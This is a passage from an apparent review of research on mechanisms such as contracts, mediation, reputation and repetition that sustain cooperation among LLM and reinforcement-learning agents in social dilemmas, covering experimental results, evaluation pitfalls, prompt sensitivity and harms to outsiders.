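- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
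- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 point, and the multiplier is 1.5.

With repetition, a model faced the same partners each round, with an 80% chance of another round. With reputation, its partners changed every round. In one version, it saw its current partners' recent games, and in the other, it also saw the recent games of those partners' earlier partners. With mediators and contracts, every player proposed one and the group voted on which to use. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract design, whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all of them signed.

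Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, that outcome can occur in a subgame perfect equilibrium under contracts or mediation. The same holds under repetition, and under reputation with the longer records, if another round is likely enough. But the bad equilibria remain, in which everyone defects whatever the others do and rejects any contract.

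The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
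| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Most of the lead contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game, the only game with more than two players. In that game, contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain, compared with 47% for mediation and 33% for repetition. These gaps are far larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediation did about equally well, and in the trust game, repetition did best.

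In a fifth game, the stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium but is risky if the other player might not cooperate. The ranking was almost reversed in this game. Average payoffs were 4.96 out of 5 with reputation based on partners' own records, 4.71 with mediation, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. Contracts therefore seem most useful when agents have a selfish reason to defect, and working one out may be an unnecessary complication when agents only need to trust one another.

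A high average can also hide unequal results. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone does. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, so its average is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

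### When better-paid models spread

Users may switch to whichever models earn the most, so Tewolde and colleagues simulated this selection. They started with equal shares of the six models and calculated each model's average earnings against the current mix. They then increased the shares of the models that earned more, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

Selection raised the average score to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 0.021 because the other models outcompeted GPT-4o, the only one that often cooperated. The researchers could not run this test for reputation because players in that design kept changing partners.

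The averages rose because models that succeeded at cooperating replaced those that did not. No model learned anything along the way. Under contracts, for example, GPT-4o would have scored only 0.37 against the final population. The result is good evidence that these mechanisms can reward cooperative models, but not that they can make every model cooperate.

### Why equal theory gave unequal results

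The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but a model still has to find it and expect the others to do the same. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms may differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and what to do about it. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history, predict what its partners will do and decide how to respond.

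The models' behaviour fits this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism. In the public goods game, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode at least half the time in the first round. Models also defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so early free-riding could easily spread.

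The theoretical guarantees also differed slightly. The theorem assumes that players see the whole history, but the models were given only the last three rounds. For histories this short, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which cooperation may depend on threats that a selfish player would not carry out.

Mediation and contracts also benefited from the proposal stage, because the group often needed only one good design. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding in every case. Proposed mediators were less reliable in that game, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the winning one. If a mediator contributes only when all three players delegate, a single player who doesn't delegate prevents cooperation.

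Tewolde warns that CoopEval compared particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The voting procedure may have helped contracts and mediators, while the models had no way to agree on how to judge one another's reputations. RepuNet's reputation system, which added gossip and let agents drop partners, produced far more cooperation, although in different games and with different models. CoopEval's ranking is therefore reasonable evidence about the designs it tested, but weak evidence that reputation is inherently worse than contracts.

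### What an agreement takes for granted

*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists the Coase theorem's demanding conditions: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. Its experiment suggests that property rights have only a limited effect on efficiency.

Enforcement is harder to do without. If nobody collects the levy in the seven-agent game, an agent can sign, withhold its tokens and keep the full 47.4. The enforcer also has to know which agents withheld tokens. If it detects only half of the withheld tokens, the levy must exceed 1.54 tokens rather than 0.771 to deter free-riding. In CoopEval and in Christoffersen and colleagues' simulations, software monitored every action and changed the scores automatically, so the experiments don't show how well contracts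 work when agents can hide what they do or refuse to pay.

Contracts also require something agents can transfer. Tokens are easy to hand over, but a payment may not make up for the loss of something its owner values for personal reasons. A mediator avoids this problem and doesn't have to check what its members did, because it acts for them. But the members have to trust it to follow its announced plan and be able to give up control of their actions.

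An agreement that benefits its members may harm outsiders. Jackson and Wilkie showed that binding promises can help two competing firms keep prices at the monopoly level, at their customers' expense.

### Larger groups

The levy works in a group of any size. It never needs to be more than 1 token, because an agent can't gain more than the token it withholds. But getting everyone to sign becomes much harder as the group grows. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of signing, all the agents sign 86% of the time in a group of three, 70% of the time in a group of seven and only 3% of the time in a group of 70. A mediator that needs every agent to delegate has the same problem.

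Agents may also deliberately refuse to negotiate. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) modelled negotiations that people can choose not to join. All the equilibria they considered were efficient with two players, but in some situations with more than two, none were.

As with voluntary agreements to share rewards, each of the seven agents would do best by staying out while the others join. Requiring all seven signatures doesn't remove this temptation if the agents foresee that, once one refuses, the other six would rather sign a new contract among themselves than go without one. In a group of two, nobody can hold out in this way, because the other agent would have no one left to sign with.

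The group could prevent this by committing never to negotiate a smaller agreement, but something would have to enforce that commitment too. CoopEval did not test the problem, since its players voted on one contract and could not negotiate another after a refusal.

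## How far can the simulations be trusted?

Most experiments with language models have used a handful of agents, often copies of one model, for 10 to 15 rounds. An incentive design that stops free-riding under those conditions may fail with other partners, different wording or more rounds. The usual measures can also miss such a failure.

### What a sound test needs

An incentive design has to be tested in a real dilemma, because a test can't show that the design works if selfish agents would have cooperated without it. Hughes and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to check whether Cleanup and Harvest are real dilemmas. The check matters because selfish agents in Externality Mushrooms learned to cooperate once they had practised in smaller groups.

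The test also needs a baseline that removes only the design. RepuNet gave its agents both reputations and the freedom to drop partners, so its results can't separate the two effects. The results should also account for any incentive payments the design makes. IQ-Flow appeared to earn more than MetaGrad in Escape Room only because its totals left out these payments.

Researchers should test agents with partners they did not train with and against free-riders that adapt, because a program that always withholds is an easy opponent. If a group punishes anyone who contributes 5 tokens or fewer, a learning free-rider will soon contribute 6. Researchers could look for such loopholes by freezing the policies of a cooperative group and training a selfish newcomer against it.

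Finally, a few runs are weak evidence that a design works. A design that works only 55% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in five runs out of five. Adding agents to each run doesn't solve this. Agents in the same run react to the same events, so three runs with ten agents each are closer to three independent observations than to 30.

### Measures that disagree

No single number describes how well a group is doing. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, proposed four measures that later studies often use. Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is early if they strip the resource at the start. Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to temporarily removed by another agent's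 beam. If *R*ᵢ is what agent *i* earns and *n* is the group size, equality is

1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*n* × Σᵢ *R*ᵢ)

This equality measure is 1 when everyone earns the same and 1/*n* when one agent gets everything. Studies of pool games usually also report the contribution rate, the share of their tokens that agents put in. Studies of fisheries report how long the stock survives.

The table applies such measures to five fishers on the 100-ton lake over 12 months. A catch of up to 10 tons counts as restraint, the closest equivalent to contributing.

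| What the fishers take each month | Restrained catches | Total catch | Equality | Months the lake lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each | 100% | 600 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 5 tons each | 100% | 300 | 1.0 | 12 |
| One takes 30 tons, four take 5 | 80% | 600 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 20 tons each | 0% | 100 | 1.0 | 1 |

Survival alone does not distinguish the first three groups, even though the second caught half of what it could have and one member of the third took six times as much as anyone else. Equality alone is also misleading, because the group that emptied the lake scored perfectly on it.

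Contribution rates can be just as misleading. Suppose all seven agents in the pool game contribute everything, but each also spends 3 tokens a round punishing the others equally. The contribution rate is 100%, yet each agent ends with 20 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed.

In Perolat and colleagues' own experiment, twelve agents learned to pick apples in an early version of Harvest, where they could shoot one another to remove the target for 25 steps. At first they wandered at random and the apples lasted. After about 900 episodes they had become good enough at picking to strip the orchard, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. They then learned to shoot one another, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. Efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined.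 Judged only by efficiency and sustainability, the recovery could have been mistaken for restraint.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can do well just by adapting to one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests to detect this. Agents may train in a simulated world without limit, but during the test they share it with agents they haven't trained with and can't learn any further. The first version had over 80 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 tests.

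In a resident test, the trained agents are the majority, so a researcher can see whether a few strangers ruin their cooperation. In a visitor test, they are the minority and may have to adopt the strangers' customs. In a universalization test, every player is a copy of the same agent, which exposes agents that depend on others doing a different job. In Clean Up, for example, an agent that had learned only to harvest would get no apples when playing with copies of itself.

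The strangers are also learning agents, which the researchers trained to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, some of them clean only if others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that shared rewards among all players. In a world based on the stag hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent scored about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but closer to random play in tests with unfamiliar partners, because they had met only cooperators and defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also did worse than selfish ones on average across the tests. But in Clean Up, only the prosocial versions learned to do significantly better than random. These results are good evidence that a high score among training partners can overstate how well reward shaping works, but they don't show that selfish training is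 better in a social dilemma.

Melting Pot never tested agents against a free-rider that had trained against them. The researchers did train "exploiters" for each test to estimate the highest possible score, but these learned to exploit the unfamiliar agents supplied by the test.

The 2024 Concordia contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), applied the same approach to language models. The 25 teams submitted agents that all ran on the small model Gemma 2 9B, and wrote only the code around it, such as memory and prompts. In scenarios played out in ordinary language, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, villages negotiated an alliance, and reality show contestants played social dilemmas. In the scenario closest to free-riding, workers decided whether to strike. A large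 enough strike would raise everyone's wages, but strikers lost pay while the others kept earning.

The organisers then tested the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents did markedly better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their designs to those scenarios. The contest used one small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they do show how much practice scores can overstate an agent's performance in new scenarios.

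### Do language models respond to incentives at all?

Contracts, fines and taxes work only on agents that change their behaviour when the payoffs change. An agent that contributes out of habit will look cooperative under any design, even an ineffective one.

In June 2026, Teo compared people with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played the ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues had used in their study of 16 cities. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round among the human players in St. Gallen, but rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round among models of every size. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the largest model kept giving its usual amount in all but one setting.

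Punishment also failed to raise the models' contributions. People contribute about 12 tokens more in the last round when they can punish one another, but these models contributed 0.25 to 2.3 tokens less. Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and two of those did so from the first round, before there was anything to retaliate for. A researcher who tested punishment only on these models would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work on people.

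The largest model did contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, and it gave more when told that the others were giving more. Teo's explanation is that a model recognises the type of game and retrieves a typical way of playing it, without working through the consequences round by round. That fits the results, but a model's choices alone can't show how it arrived at them.

The October 2026 study *Cooperation Without Adaptation* offers a sharper test. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses, with probability *p*, whatever they kept. The group does best by contributing nothing if *p* is below one half and exactly 120 units if it is above.

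Four of the five models contributed about an equal share, 20 units, at every positive level of risk. Extreme caution could explain this, since a very cautious agent would contribute to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. It can't explain contributions at zero risk, which only reduce the giver's payoff and help nobody. The table shows how much each model gave at zero risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, told that only its own payoff matters |
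|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Telling the models to care only about their own payoff removed most of the waste, but most of them still didn't adjust their contributions to the risk. Under that instruction, only Luna gave little at a 10% risk (7.7 units) and its full share at 90% (20.1). When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but their play in the same games hardly changed with the risk.

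Success rates don't measure how much agents contributed beyond what was needed. Groups of Gemini agents and groups of Grok agents both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's agents could expect to keep 20 units each and Grok's only 5, because Grok's agents kept contributing after the target had been met. Some of the excess may be due to poor arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

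In another test, one model played with five scripted partners. If the partners always gave nothing, the group couldn't reach the target, and if they always gave 4, it would reach the target without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model consistently did so.

### Are the models too small or too old?

A fair objection to Teo's results is that small or older models may not represent current ones. Teo acknowledges that Affonso found last-round defection in larger models. In Malenfant's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices tracked its own payoff almost exactly. Tewolde reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, at least when told to maximise their own points.

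The objection is weaker against the October study. Its five models were in commercial use, and the researchers chose them because a company might plausibly use them to run many agents at once. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems. But the results are still relevant to large groups of agents, where cheap models are attractive.

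Models appear to differ too much to assume that results from one apply to the others. Before crediting an incentive design with preventing free-riding, researchers should check that the agents respond to payoffs, for instance by including a condition in which contributing has no benefit.

### The right average from the wrong behaviour

A simulation can match a human group's average cooperation without reproducing how its members behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which 1,229 people, divided between two networks, played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They tried nine open-weight models and chose a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human results.

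The Llama agents' cooperation fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's did, but individual agents varied less than people did. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals, while the agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but didn't correct this difference in how they responded to neighbours.

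Such differences matter for incentive designs, which act on individuals. Suppose the seven agents put 60 tokens into the pool. Three may have given everything and four nothing, or all seven may have given about 8.6. A rule that expels anyone who gives nothing would remove four agents in the first case and none in the second, although the average contribution is the same.

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep cooperating when the other members of their group change. Groups of ten agents, running GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a shared pool. In some groups, one or two members were simple programs that always contributed everything. Agents saw only the group's average contribution in anonymous games, but saw what each member gave in public ones.

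Without seeded cooperators, contributions declined. One seeded cooperator nearly cancelled the decline, and two reversed it. Making contributions public helped about as much as adding one seeded cooperator. Each agent then played a single round with nine strangers. On average, having previously played with seeded cooperators made no significant difference. GPT-4.1 contributed very little in this round, except after public games with two seeded cooperators.

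The experiment can't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the agents had complied strategically and had not adopted a norm. An agent took only a summary of its beliefs into the last game, and nobody could reward or punish it afterwards, so a sincere reciprocator might also have stopped giving. Each condition also had only three runs, with the models' randomness set to zero. The results do suggest that designers shouldn't expect cooperation to persist once they remove whatever supports it.

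### Wording and familiar games

Small changes in a prompt can matter as much as the incentives. Teo described the same punishment, with the same costs, in four ways. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". In the October study, deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's contributions from 18.4 units to 34.7. Paraphrasing the rules cut Grok's from 35.1 to 20.6. Curvo and colleagues had found that more models reached a sustainable outcome in GovSim's fishery problem when it was presented as a house full of rubbish.

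A result from one prompt may be due to its wording rather than to the incentive design. Testing several wordings is easy, and a design whose effect disappears when the prompt is paraphrased is unlikely to be reliable in use.

A model's familiarity with the games is harder to remove. Prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games fill textbooks and research papers, so a model may already have learned the standard answer in training. The October study's original prompt named the game. Researchers can test for familiarity by changing the payoffs until the standard answer is wrong. If the multiplier in the seven-agent game were 8, for example, a selfish agent should contribute everything. A model that still withheld its tokens and cited the Nash equilibrium would be repeating the standard answer instead of using the new payoffs.

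### Ten rounds and the long run

Many designs are meant to work indefinitely, but a ten-round test may end before anything goes wrong. If a rule ends cooperation permanently after one missed contribution, and seven agents each miss 1% of rounds by accident, the rule would still look flawless in about 49% of ten-round tests. Over 500 rounds, a missed contribution is practically certain.

Short tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the five fishers take 10 tons each for 11 months and then empty the lake in the twelfth, they catch 650 tons, compared with 600 if they fish sustainably all year. Short tests can undervalue useful incentives too. Punishment looks wasteful in ten-round games with people but is clearly worthwhile in games of 50 rounds. Perolat and colleagues' learning agents would have seemed harmless after a few hundred episodes and hopeless after 1,500, although they later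 recovered.

Population size can reverse a result in the same way. In the October study, the researchers simulated agents that tended to copy whichever model earned more. In a population of six, all playing at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, because whoever gives less at a table always earns more than the others there. In a population of 30 spread over many tables, groups that missed the target fell behind groups that reached it, so selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was moderate or high. The result changed at a population of only seven or eight.

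### What carries over to people?

Simulations can help find a rule that works for people, as long as people are part of the process. Koster and colleagues trained their planner for a shared pool on simulated players that imitated human ones, then tested it on real groups. They also tried their simpler version of the rule on simulated players first, but the human experiments make the result convincing.

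Mixed groups raise a further problem, because the presence of AI may change how people behave. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had participants play one round of a pool game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. People who were not allowed to use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody in the group was allowed to, but 7.39, about 22% less, when they knew some of the others might use it. In the second case, they also felt less close to the other members and thought that others would consider a lower contribution appropriate.

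Their suspicion was reasonable for some AI systems but not for others. When the researchers asked for advice on the same game 100 times, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times.

The evidence for the fall is moderate, since a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.042 with about 80 people in each condition. It also comes from a single round, in which people had only their expectations to guide them.

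*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no such effect over ten rounds. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one program, which the researchers labelled either as a human or as an AI. Contributions depended mainly on what the group and the participant had given in the previous round. The label made no detectable difference, and the data rule out an effect larger than 5% of the endowment. Atella-Suri and Kube found a gap of about 11%.

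The two experiments are compatible, because an AI player is different from a person who takes advice from one, and people may set their initial suspicions aside once they see how much the group contributes. Mutzner and colleagues showed participants only the group's total contribution, so nobody could tell what the supposed AI had done. Reputation and targeted punishment require that information, and people might treat an AI differently when they can see it free-ride.

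### Cooperation at other people's expense

All the measures so far count only the agents in the game. Suppose each token the seven agents contribute also does 1 token of damage to people outside the group. Full contribution then earns the agents 84 tokens a round and does 140 tokens of damage to outsiders, yet the scores for contribution rate, total payoff and equality would still be perfect.

Tewolde therefore argues that evaluations should report who gains and who loses from cooperation, and proposes a "mechanism card" for each design that would list its requirements, its guarantees and any safety failures in tests. Melting Pot does part of this by also measuring how much the strangers earn. On average, they earned more alongside prosocial agents than selfish ones. But the strangers are also players in the game, and most simulations of free-riding include nobody outside the game whom cooperation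 could harm.

Free-riding can benefit outsiders, most clearly when sellers collude, as in Jackson and Wilkie's example. The free-rider is the company that undercuts the others, and customers gain from it. A contract, reputation system or fine that keeps members contributing to a pool could also keep that company from lowering its price.
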